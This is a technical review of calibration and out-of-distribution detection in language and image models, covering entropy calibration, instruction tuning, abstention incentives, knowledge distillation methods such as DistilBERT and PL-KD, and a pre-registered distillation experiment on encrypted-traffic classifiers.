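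There is less evidence on whether size helps under shift for language models than for image models. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* describes work in which larger models evaluated their own answers better, but calibration was worse on complex and out-of-distribution tasks. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a much milder change, rewording. Larger models had somewhat better confidence estimates under rewording, but the trend varied across models and methods of measuring confidence. XLM-R's results in other languages go against the trend.

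### Calibration over a whole text

A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, and a few sentences into a long reply, it has written most of those tokens itself. If they no longer resemble anything a person would write, the model's own output becomes input unlike its training data.

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measured this drift by comparing two averages:

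$$H = \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim \hat p}\bigl[-\log \hat p(Y)\bigr], \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim p^*}\bigl[-\log \hat p(Y)\bigr]$$

A model $\hat p$ is entropy calibrated when its entropy $H$, the average of $-\log \hat p$ over texts it generates, equals its log loss $\mathcal{L}$, the same average over texts that people wrote. If $H$ is higher than $\mathcal{L}$, the model is too uncertain as it writes, and its text tends to become incoherent. If $H$ is lower, the model is overconfident, and its text tends to become repetitive.

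In one experiment, models with up to about 70 billion parameters completed Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs from their beginnings. The log loss per token stayed level or fell slightly over the course of human text, but the entropy per token kept rising over the course of the models' own text. For articles and stories, it rose about as fast in large models as in small ones.

Cao and colleagues describe calibration error as a power law in scale, proportional to $N^{\beta}$ at scale $N$. With an exponent of −0.10, a tenfold increase in scale multiplies the error by $10^{-0.10} \approx 0.79$, a reduction of about a fifth. Cutting the error to a tenth takes a scale $10^{10}$ times larger, so scaling alone is not a practical remedy.

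The exponent of −0.10 is a theoretical prediction for the stories, and the measured exponents vary around it. For articles and stories, they were about 0.0 in two older model families, Llama 2 and Pythia, and about −0.13 in two newer ones, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. For programs, they were −0.2 in the older families and −0.35 in the newer ones. A tenfold reduction would require a scale about 50 million times larger at −0.13 and about 700 times larger at −0.35.

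The prediction assumes that the $i$-th most common token has a frequency proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, and that a model derails whenever it produces a token that it saw only once in training. After $m$ training tokens, the probability of producing such a token is proportional to $m^{1/\alpha - 1}$. The exponent is −0.10 for the stories ($\alpha = 1.114$) and −0.33 for the programs ($\alpha = 1.5$). Human language has so many rare words that more data always adds new ones that the model has seen only once. The theory is only a rough guide, since it predicts that the error for the Wikipedia articles should grow slightly with scale, which did not happen.

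In a cascade, then, checking the customer's message before the model replies can't catch problems that develop during the reply. A larger model would be more accurate, but by this measure its text would drift at a similar rate.

### Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

Companies usually fine-tune a pretrained language model on examples of requests and good responses (instruction tuning) before deploying it. They often follow this with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for responses that a scoring system rates highly.

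Instruction tuning generally makes calibration worse. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on equal amounts of two kinds of data, one written by volunteers and the other generated by a GPT model from a small set of examples. The generated data harmed calibration more, probably because it was less varied, and the harm grew with further passes through the data. On MMLU, one pass through the volunteers' data improved calibration, but later passes reversed the gain. LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, largely prevented the harm. Liu, Khalifa and Wang found that Vicuna-13B, a version of LLaMA-13B fine-tuned on conversations, was also much worse calibrated than the original.

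This resembles the mechanism that Guo and colleagues described in image networks, where long training on a narrow dataset raises confidence faster than accuracy. Comparisons between model sizes can mislead when the models differ in their later training. A large chat model may be worse calibrated than a small model that has only been pretrained because of its later training rather than its size.

Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning removed the excess entropy in whole generated texts but raised log loss on human text, and it left the largest models with too little entropy. Sampling at a lower temperature involves the same trade-off. They prove that a method could in principle correct the entropy without raising the log loss, but the one they describe requires far too much computation to use.

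The effect of reinforcement learning on calibration is less certain. Zhu and colleagues applied it to their instruction-tuned LLaMA-7B, using a reward model trained on GPT-4's rankings of responses, and calibration got no worse over three passes. This is limited evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless, because instruction tuning had already harmed calibration and they used LoRA, which had limited the harm in that earlier stage. The experiment also provides little evidence about rewards for correct answers, which create a different incentive.

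### Why capability alone does not produce abstention

Suppose training gives a model a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining to answer and $-c$ for a wrong one. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering has an expected reward of $p - c(1-p)$, which is better than declining only if

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

When errors carry no penalty ($c = 0$), guessing is worthwhile if there is any chance of success. Training on such a reward can raise a model's accuracy from 40% to 90%, but because the reward never favors declining over guessing, the model may still guess on every question it can't answer.

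The measurements fit this reasoning. The larger Gemma 3 model answers far more science questions correctly, but its stated confidence is no better an indicator of which answers are wrong. The earlier results on refusals also fit. The larger Qwen3 models did not always refuse more off-topic questions, and a few training updates in *AbstentionOPSD* improved abstention without a larger model.

When wrong answers are penalized, abstaining can score better than answering. With a penalty of $c = 1$, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 50%, and with $c = 9$, only when it is above 90%. The online shop could set its cut-off the same way if it knew how the harm of a wrong reply compares with the benefit of a right one. But the rule needs the actual probability of being right, and a model that reports 95% on the smoking charger will answer under either penalty, even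 if that figure is far too high.

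## Distilled students compared with their teachers

Comparing a distilled student with its teacher shows how much detection ability is lost when a cascade runs the student first. Comparing the student with a directly trained model of the same size isolates the effect of learning to imitate the teacher. In self-distillation, the student and teacher have the same architecture, so the teacher is also the directly trained control, and differences between the two are not due to size.

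### DistilBERT and BERT

The clearest loss appears in text. DistilBERT has half as many layers as BERT Base and learned to match BERT's predictions during pretraining. Hendrycks and colleagues included it in their experiment with SST-2 film reviews, with MSP as the score:

| Novel text | DistilBERT AUROC | BERT Base AUROC | DistilBERT FAR95 | BERT Base FAR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 82% | 83% | 39% | 35% |
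| Multi30K | 86% | 93% | 37% | 22% |
| RTE | 83% | 89% | 43% | 32% |
| SNLI | 86% | 92% | 38% | 28% |
| WMT16 | 80% | 85% | 56% | 48% |
| Mean | 83.1% | 88.1% | 42.5% | 33.0% |

DistilBERT detects out-of-distribution texts less well than BERT Base on all five sources. To catch 95% of the novel texts, a cascade would defer an average of 42.5% of ordinary film reviews (the FAR95) with DistilBERT as its first model, compared with 33.0% with BERT Base. DistilBERT still does better than every model that isn't a pretrained transformer, the best of which had a mean AUROC of 72.5% and a FAR95 of 63.1%. Its FAR95 is also about the same as that of RoBERTa (43.0%), a much larger model.

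DistilBERT is smaller than BERT and was trained to reproduce BERT's outputs, so either difference could explain its worse detection. Size alone seems an unlikely explanation, because BERT Base has about a third of BERT Large's parameters and its mean AUROC is only 0.3 points lower. But detection might worsen quickly below some size, and only a comparison with a model of DistilBERT's architecture trained without distillation could separate the two causes. DistilBERT was distilled on general text and then fine-tuned on labeled sentiment data, so the result applies to distilled pretraining, not to distilling a sentiment classifier.

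### Image students

Lee and Cheon (2020), in *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks*, found that distilled image classifiers detected out-of-distribution inputs about as well as their teachers. They trained Wide ResNets on house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, distilled each one into a new network of the same architecture, and tested both on five sets of novel images. Student and teacher had similar AUROCs in every comparison. Because the students were the same size as their teachers, this suggests that distillation does no harm by itself, but it can't show whether a smaller student would do worse.

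*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compared distilled versions of five architectures with ordinary versions of the same size. MSP worked better on the distilled versions, as it did in the matched pairs that Galil and colleagues studied. Results for other scores were mixed. KNN, the nearest-neighbor detector, improved by 26.95% on a distilled ResNet-50 but got worse by 8.96% on a distilled DeiT-B, a vision transformer.

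With an ordinary ResNet-50, KNN had an error rate of 69.2%, the worst of nine detectors. If the 26.95% improvement is in percentage points, as in the paper's other comparisons, KNN's error on the distilled network was still about 42%, compared with 31.6% for MSP on the ordinary network.

The error rate is also unusual because it counts a mistake whenever the detector rejects an image that the classifier labels correctly or accepts one that it labels wrongly. Half of the eight test sets contain only known classes. Distillation often makes a student more accurate, which can lower this error rate even if the student is no better at detecting new classes. Still, it makes sense that MSP benefited more consistently than KNN. The usual distillation loss acts on the student's probabilities, which MSP uses, but does little to constrain the arrangement of the student's features, which KNN relies on.

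### Why students with enough capacity still differ

A student can have the same AUROC as its teacher but make different errors. For example, each might miss 20% of novel images, with no image missed by both. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) therefore measured agreement, the share of images that the student and teacher assign to the same class.

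Researchers distilled a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-100 into another ResNet-56, using only the teacher's outputs and no labels. The student could in principle match the teacher exactly by learning the same weights. Yet the two agreed on fewer than 80% of test images, even after the researchers added many synthetic images to the distillation data. Agreement exceeded 99% in a much easier task, distilling a small LeNet-5 that recognizes handwritten digits.

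One possible cause is that the student sees too few examples to determine the teacher's behavior. More varied examples helped a little. With a group of five ResNet-56 networks as the teacher, agreement rose from 84.5% with ordinary cropping and flipping to 86% with MixUp, the best alternative. But the students also failed to match their teachers on the distillation images themselves. In self-distillation, agreement on those images fell to 95% with 50,000 synthetic images and to about 60% with the heaviest distortions. More varied data therefore make it harder to train the student to match the teacher, even though they give more information about the teacher's behavior.

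To find out whether training was the obstacle, Stanton and colleagues distilled a smaller network, ResNet-20, into itself. Agreement on the training images was 79% after 300 passes through the data and only 83% after 5,000. They then started the student from a mixture of the teacher's final weights $\theta_t$ and random weights $\theta_r$:

$$\theta_s = \lambda\,\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_r$$

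Training settled on a poor solution with $\lambda = 0.25$ but reached nearly 100% agreement with $\lambda = 0.375$. So a perfect student exists, but ordinary training finds it only when it starts close by. Starting from the weights the teacher had before its own training made no difference.

The earlier two-feature example assumed a student that imitates its teacher perfectly on familiar inputs and errs only on unfamiliar ones. Real students also differ from their teachers on familiar inputs, and extra capacity had very little effect on how much they differed. So in iterated amplification, using the same network as the student and as part of the teacher doesn't guarantee close imitation.

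There was also a theoretical reason to distill on more varied inputs. When Stanton and colleagues tried distilling on random noise and on out-of-distribution images, the students became less accurate on in-distribution test images and agreed less with their teachers on them. They didn't measure whether these students became better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs, which might have made up for the lower accuracy and agreement.

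### Teachers trained on outliers

Another approach is to improve the teacher's response to novel inputs first and hope that the student picks it up. Outlier exposure fine-tunes a classifier on some novel images, with equal probability for every class as the target. If $H$ is the cross-entropy, $y$ the label and $U$ the uniform distribution over classes, the loss is

$$H(y, p_{\text{familiar}}) + \lambda\, H(U, p_{\text{outlier}})$$

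Lee and Cheon trained teachers in this way and distilled them using familiar images only. The student's strengths followed the teacher's. When they changed the outliers, the teacher improved on different novel sets, and so did the student, which had never seen an outlier. For one teacher, they also trained a DenseNet student with half as many parameters (1.1 million instead of 2.2 million). These are the AUROCs:

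| Novel images | Teacher | Student, same architecture | Student, DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 84.3% | 91.0% | 93.3% |
| Clothing | 95.2% | 96.0% | 96.6% |
| House numbers | 94.2% | 94.5% | 94.2% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 99.99% | 99.94% | 99.94% |
| Tiny ImageNet (the teacher's outliers) | 99.99% | 99.78% | 99.83% |

The smaller student detects outliers almost as well as its teacher, and does better than the teacher on handwritten digits. This is the most encouraging result for small students in the literature covered here. The student must have learned what the teacher knew about outliers from the teacher's probabilities on familiar images. Those probabilities evidently contained much of that information here, where there are more classes, although in the two-feature example they contained nothing about the missing feature.

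The evidence is limited, though. It comes from one pair of architectures, and most of the novel images look quite unlike the familiar ones. There is also no directly trained DenseNet for comparison, and an ordinary DenseNet might do well on handwritten digits without any teacher.

Label smoothing is equivalent to distillation from a teacher that always assigns equal probability to every class. Lee and Cheon found that it worsened detection at every strength they tried, even where it improved accuracy and calibration. They point out that label smoothing adds the same loss term as outlier exposure but applies it to familiar images, in effect training the network to treat them as outliers. Soft targets can therefore help or harm detection, depending on how they divide probability among the wrong classes.

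### Distilling an ensemble's disagreement

An ensemble combines the predictions of separately trained networks, usually by averaging their probabilities. Disagreement among the networks can be a sign that an input is novel, but averaging hides it. Suppose two networks classify images as cats or dogs. For one image, both assign 50% to each class. For another, one assigns 99% to cat and the other assigns 99% to dog. The average is 50% for each class in both cases, so ordinary distillation gives the student the same target for an ambiguous image as for one on which the networks disagree.

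Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales proposed a remedy in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2020). As Stanton and colleagues describe it, the method models the distribution that the members' predictions come from, not just their average. The student predicts a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities. It has one parameter per class, $\alpha_k = e^{z_k}$, where $z_k$ is the student's logit. Training makes the predictions $\pi^{(1)}, \dots, \pi^{(M)}$ of the $M$ members as likely as possible under this distribution:

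$$L = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log \text{Dir}\bigl(\pi^{(m)};\, \alpha(x)\bigr)$$

The average of the Dirichlet distribution is the ordinary softmax, $\alpha_k / \sum_j \alpha_j$. The larger the sum $\sum_j \alpha_j$, the more closely the predictions cluster around that average. With $\alpha = (50, 50)$, nearly all of them lie near 50%, while with $\alpha = (0.5, 0.5)$, most lie near 0% or 100%.

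The energy score is the logarithm of this sum, so it is $\log 100 = 4.6$ in the first case and $\log 1 = 0$ in the second. Classical distillation does not determine the student's energy score, but this loss makes it depend on how much the ensemble's members agree.

The training data is again a limitation. Members of an ensemble mostly agree on the images they trained on, so a student distilled on those images is trained on few examples of disagreement. It would still have to extrapolate to novel images.

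### Ranking the wrong classes

If a classifier labels an image "dog" but gives unusually little weight to wolves and coyotes, the image may not show a dog. *Mining the Shadows* (Denipitiyage, Menon and colleagues, November 2026) introduces PL-KD, a distillation loss based on this idea and named after the Plackett–Luce model of rankings. An earlier method, RankOOD, trained networks to reproduce one typical ranking of the wrong classes for each correct class. It often improved detection but lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 94.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 86.4% to 84.7% on ImageNet-200.

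PL-KD uses the teacher's probabilities for each individual image. It draws a random ranking $\pi$ of the $K$ classes, picking each next class in proportion to the teacher's probabilities for those that remain. At every position $i$, it removes the classes already picked, rescales the teacher's and student's remaining probabilities to sum to 1, and compares the two:

$$L_{\text{PL-KD}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\;\sum_{k \notin \{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_{i-1}\}} p^{t,i}_k \,\log p^{s,i}_k$$

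Here $p^{t,i}$ and $p^{s,i}$ are the rescaled probabilities of the teacher and student. The term for $i = 1$ is ordinary distillation. The later terms magnify differences among unlikely classes. Suppose the teacher gives 90% to dog, 9% to wolf and 1% to truck, while the student gives 90% to dog, 1% to wolf and 9% to truck. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is 0.18. After removing dog and rescaling, the teacher gives 90% to wolf and 10% to truck, the student gives 10% to wolf and 90% to truck, and the divergence is 1.76.

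Every network in the experiments is a ResNet-18, so PL-KD distils between models of equal size. The teacher is an ordinary classifier. The table gives FPR95 for a score called LogitGap, the largest logit minus the average of the others:

| Familiar data | Novel data | Teacher | Ordinary self-distillation | PL-KD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 61.3% | 31.3% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 41.7% | 20.0% | 19.1% |
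| CIFAR-100 | near | 54.7% | 54.5% | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 55.2% | 53.8% | 53.0% |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 54.8% | 54.2% | 51.6% |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 32.9% | 28.7% | 29.1% |

The students detect novel images better than their teachers in every row, so a student need not be worse than its teacher. On CIFAR-10 the error halves, but ordinary self-distillation achieves nearly all of that reduction. Ordinary self-distillation also has a lower FPR95 than PL-KD on far-OOD images for ImageNet-200, although Denipitiyage and colleagues write that PL-KD consistently has the lowest. Unlike RankOOD, PL-KD keeps accuracy close to or slightly above the teacher's.

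Some of the improvement over the teacher may be due to tuning. The teachers were published networks, while the researchers chose the settings for their own training using validation sets that contained novel images. The gains are also smaller when the teacher is a good detector. With a CIFAR-10 teacher trained on outliers, PL-KD lowered the near-OOD FPR95 only from 20.1% to 19.1%.

They give a formal argument for why the logits of the wrong classes should help identify novel inputs. A photograph of a dog has features specific to dogs and others that dogs share with related classes such as wolves. They assume that a novel input mistaken for a dog has a weaker version of the dog-specific features and none of the shared ones. For a linear classifier trained with a squared-error loss, they prove that ranking the wrong classes by average logit gives opposite orders for familiar dogs and for these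 novel inputs. The classes most similar to dogs rank highest for familiar dogs and lowest for the novel inputs.

The difference can be too small to see through the noise, and self-distillation makes it clearer. In this model the student's logits are $\Gamma f$, where $f$ is the teacher's logits and

$$\Gamma = (1-\omega)I + \omega F$$

The columns of $F$ are the teacher's average logits for each familiar class, and $\omega$, between 0 and 1, depends on the regularization. Multiplying by $F$ adds part of the dog logit to the wolf logit. Suppose $\omega = 0.5$ and the teacher's average logits for dog, wolf and car are (0.5, 0.1, 0) for real dogs and (0.2, −0.04, 0) for the novel inputs. Suppose also that wolves and cars have an average logit of 0.5 for their own class. The wolf logits for real dogs and novel inputs then differ by 0.14 in the teacher. In the student, they are 0.10 and −0.02,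 a difference of 0.12. But self-distillation also shrinks the noise by a quarter, so the difference relative to the noise grows by about 14%.

The proof depends heavily on its assumption about shared features. That assumption fits a texture that happens to look like fur better than it fits a jackal, which shares many features with wolves. In this model, the student is also a fixed linear function of its teacher on every input, including novel ones, which isn't guaranteed for a deep network. The proof covers ordinary self-distillation but not the ranking terms, which Denipitiyage and colleagues leave to future work.

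### Accuracy of student language models under shift

In *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (September 2026), Kannangara and Dutta examined whether distilled language models keep their teachers' accuracy on shifted data (OOD generalization). They didn't test whether the students could detect the shift.

In one study, ordinary DeBERTa and Qwen2.5 students distilled from larger models of the same families often did badly on shifted inputs. A DeBERTa student scored 82.0% on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, but 52.3% on HANS, where words shared between the sentences are a misleading clue and guessing would score about 50%. On sentiment, by contrast, moving from film reviews to business reviews lowered accuracy only from 92.7% to 91.4%.

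Their remedy starts by having GPT-4.1-mini rewrite each training text in several ways that preserve the right answer. If the teacher's predictions for the versions differ by an average distance $D$, that text gets a weight proportional to $e^{-D/\tau}$ in distillation. The student then learns less from cases where the teacher was swayed by wording. These are the results for the DeBERTa students, with accuracy for the first three tests and F1, a measure of overlap with the right answer, for the others:

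| Test | Ordinary distillation | With rewritten texts | With rewritten texts and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (familiar) | 82.0% | 85.3% | 84.7% |
| HANS | 52.3% | 61.0% | 61.5% |
| SNLI | 78.3% | 80.2% | 80.9% |
| SQuAD v2 (familiar) | 70.6% | 51.5% | 51.4% |
| NewsQA | 39.5% | 54.4% | 55.1% |
| Natural Questions | 28.2% | 51.9% | 52.1% |

Most of the gain comes from the rewritten texts, while the weights added an average of 1.6 points across both model families. This supports the theoretical prediction that more varied distillation data help a student outside its training distribution, at least for accuracy. But the gain can come with a large loss, such as the 19 points the student lost on SQuAD v2, a test of answering questions about a passage.

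Kannangara and Dutta also report that the gap between teacher and student is substantially larger on shifted data than on familiar data. DistilBERT's results in the 2020 study by Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that this isn't always so. The gap did widen when both models were trained on telephone transcripts. BERT Base led DistilBERT by 3.9 points on more transcripts and by 6.7 on letters. In reading comprehension, when both were trained on CNN articles, BERT Base's lead grew from 8.2 points on CNN to 11.9 on the *Daily Mail*. But it still led by 11.5 points on the *Daily Mail* when both were trained on that paper's articles, so the shift can explain very little of the growth. The *Daily Mail* questions were harder for DistilBERT even without a shift. And when both were trained on reviews of American restaurants, DistilBERT was slightly more accurate than BERT Base on reviews of Chinese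 and Italian restaurants and tied with it on reviews of Japanese ones.

In a cascade, a student's lost accuracy changes which inputs it should defer. If the student misclassifies letters that its teacher would classify correctly, flagging letters is no longer a waste of money. Accuracy scores don't show whether the student's confidence falls along with its accuracy.

### Does calibration pass to the student?

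Badly calibrated teachers tend to produce less accurate students. In *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) distilled 17 teachers trained on CIFAR-100 into two small networks. The teacher's calibration error explained 92% of the variation in accuracy for one student network and 90% for the other, compared with 68% and 56% for the teacher's accuracy.

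Their explanation treats an overconfident teacher's output as a mixture of well-calibrated probabilities and the bare label:

$$p = (1-k)\,p_{\text{cal}} + k\,y$$

Suppose the training loss gives the teacher's output a weight of $\lambda$ and the label a weight of $1-\lambda$. If overconfidence shifts a fraction $k$ of the teacher's output to the label, the calibrated probabilities get a weight of only $\lambda(1-k)$. With $\lambda = 0.9$ and $k = 0.5$, that is 0.45, and the label gets the other 0.55. Overconfidence thus makes distillation more like direct training, and the student loses information about the wrong classes. Correcting the teachers by temperature scaling raised student accuracy by 0.13 to 0.99 points in six pairs of related networks.

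These gains are in accuracy, and the older experiments test more directly whether calibration carries over to the student. When Stanton and colleagues distilled ensembles, the student that agreed most with its teacher was always the best calibrated, though not always the most accurate. Students distilled on the teacher's own training images were more accurate but worse calibrated than students distilled on images new to the teacher, perhaps because a network is most overconfident about images it has already learned.

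However, a student's calibration can differ from its teacher's. Lee and Cheon's CIFAR-100 teacher had an ECE of 14.8% after training on outliers, while its student had an ECE of 10.6%, which was also lower than the original network's 12.1% before training on them. A confidence cut-off chosen for the teacher can therefore be wrong for the student even on familiar inputs, so an operator has to set it from the student's own scores.

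## A pre-registered test of what a student inherits

DistilBERT's comparison with BERT did not include a small model trained without distillation, and most of the distilled image networks were no smaller than their teachers. A pre-registered experiment on encrypted internet traffic avoids both problems. One researcher compared small students with teachers about a hundred times larger, and fixed the hypotheses and analysis before seeing any test results. Some of the students were distilled, and others were trained on labels alone.

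### Recognizing services in encrypted traffic

Encryption hides what a web connection carries, but an observer can still see the size, direction and timing of its packets. These patterns differ between services, so a classifier can often tell which service someone is using. The data come from *CESNET-TLS-Year22* (Hynek, Luxemburk and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of such patterns recorded throughout 2022 on a Czech research and education network with about half a million users. It covers 180 web services in 24 categories. The labels come from the domain name that a user's device sends at the start of each connection.

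The researcher trained classifiers on 102 services and used other services as novel inputs. A novel service counts as near if it belongs to the same category as a known one, and as far otherwise. Training started in week 11, 24 or 37, and testing used 18 windows, the last of which came 35 weeks after training ended. All three start dates are after week 10, when a software update suddenly changed the recorded packet sequences. Hynek and colleagues advise against training on data from before that update and testing on data from after it.

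Teacher A is an ensemble of five networks with 11.3 million parameters in total, and the student has 101,000. On a laptop, the student takes 0.5 milliseconds per connection and teacher A takes 19. Teacher B, the control, is a single wider network with 10.3 million parameters. It is nearly as accurate as teacher A, so if a student distilled from A resembles A more than B, the teacher's accuracy can't be the reason.

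The test also included three controls without a teacher: a directly trained student, the same student after temperature scaling, and a student trained with label smoothing. The last is important because distillation is only useful if it beats label smoothing, which is simpler, as Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) point out in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*

Of the ten hypotheses, the results supported two:

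| Hypothesis | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A student distilled at $T=4$ scores inputs more like its own teacher than like the other one | 1 | Supported |
| A student distilled at $T=1$ beats temperature scaling and label smoothing, both at detection and in the quality of its probabilities | 2 (energy, MSP) | Not supported |
| The teacher's lead in detection grows with time | 2 (energy, MSP) | Reversed |
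| Distillation makes a student rely more on a misleading shortcut | 1 | Not supported |
| A teacher that relies on a shortcut passes on overconfidence | 1 | Supported |
| Such a teacher also worsens its student's detection | 1 | Reversed |
| Distilling the ensemble's distribution of predictions improves detection over ordinary distillation | 2 (energy, MSP) | Not supported |

### The advantage that the energy score missed

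By the energy score, teacher A and the directly trained student were equally good at detecting novel services. Teacher A has about 110 times as many parameters and is clearly more accurate. The table shows averages over the 18 windows. Macro-F1 is a measure of accuracy that gives every service equal weight, and both distilled students learned from teacher A:

| Model | Macro-F1 | Energy AUROC | MSP AUROC | Mahalanobis AUROC, compared with direct student |
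|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 0.860 | 0.836 | 0.868 | +0.073 |
| Student, trained directly | 0.806 | 0.835 | 0.844 | 0 |
| Student, distilled at $T=1$ | 0.806 | 0.834 | 0.843 | −0.003 |
| Student, distilled at $T=4$ | 0.790 | 0.809 | 0.824 | +0.076 |
| Student, label smoothing | 0.797 | 0.814 | 0.836 | +0.087 |

The equal energy AUROCs could mean either that the teacher was no better at detecting novelty or that its advantage didn't show in its logits. The researcher went back to the same trained models and scored their features. Teacher A's AUROC was higher than the directly trained student's by 0.073 with the Mahalanobis score and by 0.034 with the distance to the tenth-nearest training example. The teacher was therefore better at detecting novelty, but the energy score didn't show this advantage and MSP showed only part of it.

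The student distilled at $T=4$ recovered all of the Mahalanobis lead, and the one distilled at $T=1$ recovered none. But the $T=4$ student was worse than the directly trained one by energy and MSP, so an operator who compared the two by energy alone would reject the student whose features separate novel services better.

The last column shows that a logit-based comparison can miss a real difference between two models. The same thing happened in the two-feature example, where information about $x_2$ appeared in the larger model's features but not in its confidence. The column doesn't show that a Mahalanobis gate would beat an energy gate on the same student, because it gives differences between models on one score.

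### Why a temperature of 1 transmits almost nothing

The researcher chose $T=1$ for the main distilled student because it gave the best accuracy on validation data. But the teacher was about 96% accurate and very confident, so at $T=1$ its probabilities were almost the same as the labels. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* describes this problem with handwritten digits. A teacher might give one image of a 2 a one-in-a-million probability of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion probability of being a 7, and do the reverse for another image. The difference shows which 2s resemble 3s, but the probabilities are too small to affect the training loss much.

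A higher temperature magnifies such differences. Suppose a teacher gives two inputs the same top class, with logits (10, 2, 0) for one and (10, 0, 2) for the other:

| | Probabilities, first input | Probabilities, second input | Divergence between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T=1$ | 0.9996, 0.0003, 0.00005 | 0.9996, 0.00005, 0.0003 | 0.0006 |
| $T=4$ | 0.821, 0.111, 0.067 | 0.821, 0.067, 0.111 | 0.022 |

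The classical distillation loss also multiplies this divergence by $T^2 = 16$, which raises the second figure to 0.35. The penalty for a student that does not distinguish the two inputs is therefore roughly 600 times larger at $T=4$ than at $T=1$.

The higher temperature lowered the student's macro-F1 by 1.6 points. Engineers who tune the temperature for accuracy alone may therefore choose a setting that transfers almost none of the teacher's information about the wrong classes.

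### Whether a student takes after its own teacher

To test for inheritance, the researcher compared how the models' energy scores ranked 3.5 million test connections. Even the directly trained student correlated more with teacher A (0.749) than with teacher B (0.707), because averaging five networks removes some of their individual quirks. The test therefore subtracts this built-in preference. If $\rho(s, t)$ is the rank correlation between student $s$ and teacher $t$, and $d$ is the directly trained student, the shift for a student of teacher A is

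$$\bigl[\rho(s, A) - \rho(s, B)\bigr] - \bigl[\rho(d, A) - \rho(d, B)\bigr]$$

At $T=4$, teacher A's student shifted toward A by 0.007 and teacher B's student shifted toward B by 0.026. At $T=1$, neither shift differed from zero. The result for teacher A is statistically significant but weak. Its shift is only slightly larger than 0.006, the median difference between the directly trained student's correlations with any two of teacher A's five networks, even though nothing in that student's training favors one of the five over another. The shift toward A was also absent in the nine windows from the first start date.

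Follow-up experiments strengthen the case for inheritance. The researcher distilled one student from each of two networks in teacher A, which differ only in random seed. The two students shifted toward their own teachers by 0.022 and 0.019. A third student, trained only on teacher A's top answers, showed no shift. Students must therefore inherit the pattern from the teacher's probabilities, not from its top answers.

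### Why label smoothing did better

The $T=4$ student's better features may not depend on information from the teacher, because label smoothing, which uses no teacher, improved the features more. Label smoothing favors a fixed gap between the correct class's logit and every other logit (7.6 for 102 services at this experiment's strength of 0.05). Müller and colleagues show that a network meets this target by pulling each class into a tight cluster, about equally far from all the others. The Mahalanobis score assumes that every class has the same covariance, and tight, regular clusters probably fit that assumption better.

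Tighter clusters help only if novel inputs move inward more slowly than familiar ones. Bahri, Jiang and colleagues (2021) found this pattern with label smoothing in *Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Suppose label smoothing reduces a familiar input's distance to its nearest training example from 1 to 0.5, and a novel input's from 2 to 1.6. Both are now closer to the training data, but the novel input has gone from twice as far away as the familiar one to 3.2 times as far. With house numbers as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the novel data, label smoothing raised the AUROC of the paper's nearest-neighbor detector from 0.722 to 0.855.

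Bahri and colleagues also saw early signs that repeated self-distillation has a similar effect. Soft targets might then improve a student's features whether or not the teacher encodes anything about novelty. Müller and colleagues found that label smoothing nearly erases information a teacher could supply about how much an individual image resembles each of the other classes, so the gain from smoothing can't depend on that information.

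Detection by energy and MSP was still worse with label smoothing than with direct training. A possible reason is that label smoothing lowers the top logit more when a prediction is likely to be right than when it is likely to be wrong, as Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) show in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*. Familiar inputs that the network recognizes easily then lose some of the high logits that set them apart. Xia and colleagues studied the detection of wrong answers, not novel inputs, but the same mechanism could affect both.

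Among the label-smoothing results, only those for feature-based scores depart from earlier findings that smoothing harms detection, although the researcher presents the results in general as a departure. Detection by energy and MSP got worse, as Lee and Cheon found for images, while detection by feature-based scores improved, in agreement with Bahri and colleagues. Krumpl and colleagues found a similar split between the two kinds of score under newer training recipes.

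### Near and far services

The directly trained student was better than either teacher at detecting near services by energy, but not by MSP:

| Model | Near, energy | Far, energy | Near, MSP | Far, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 0.805 | 0.840 | 0.836 | 0.872 |
| Teacher B | 0.788 | 0.848 | 0.794 | 0.859 |
| Student, trained directly | 0.846 | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.847 |
| Student, distilled from A at $T=4$ | 0.788 | 0.812 | 0.794 | 0.829 |

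The energy result for near services is surprising because larger DINOv3 models had their clearest advantage on near-OOD images. However, the DINOv3 comparison used feature-based scores, while this one used only logit-based scores. A larger classifier may also be more confident that an unknown service is a known one from the same category.

The $T=4$ student's energy AUROC on near services was 0.058 lower than the directly trained student's, and also lower than its teacher's. Distillation can evidently bring a student closer to its teacher's weaknesses. The directly trained student would have been the better choice here for a cascade that defers by energy score.

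### A year of changing traffic

Traffic classifiers go out of date as services change. In tests by Hynek and colleagues, average accuracy fell from 96.3% one week after training to 90.5% eight weeks after. The researcher expected a small student to lose its ability to detect novel services faster than its teacher. Instead, Teacher A's lead over the student distilled at $T=1$ shrank by about 0.0004 a week by energy and 0.0003 by MSP.

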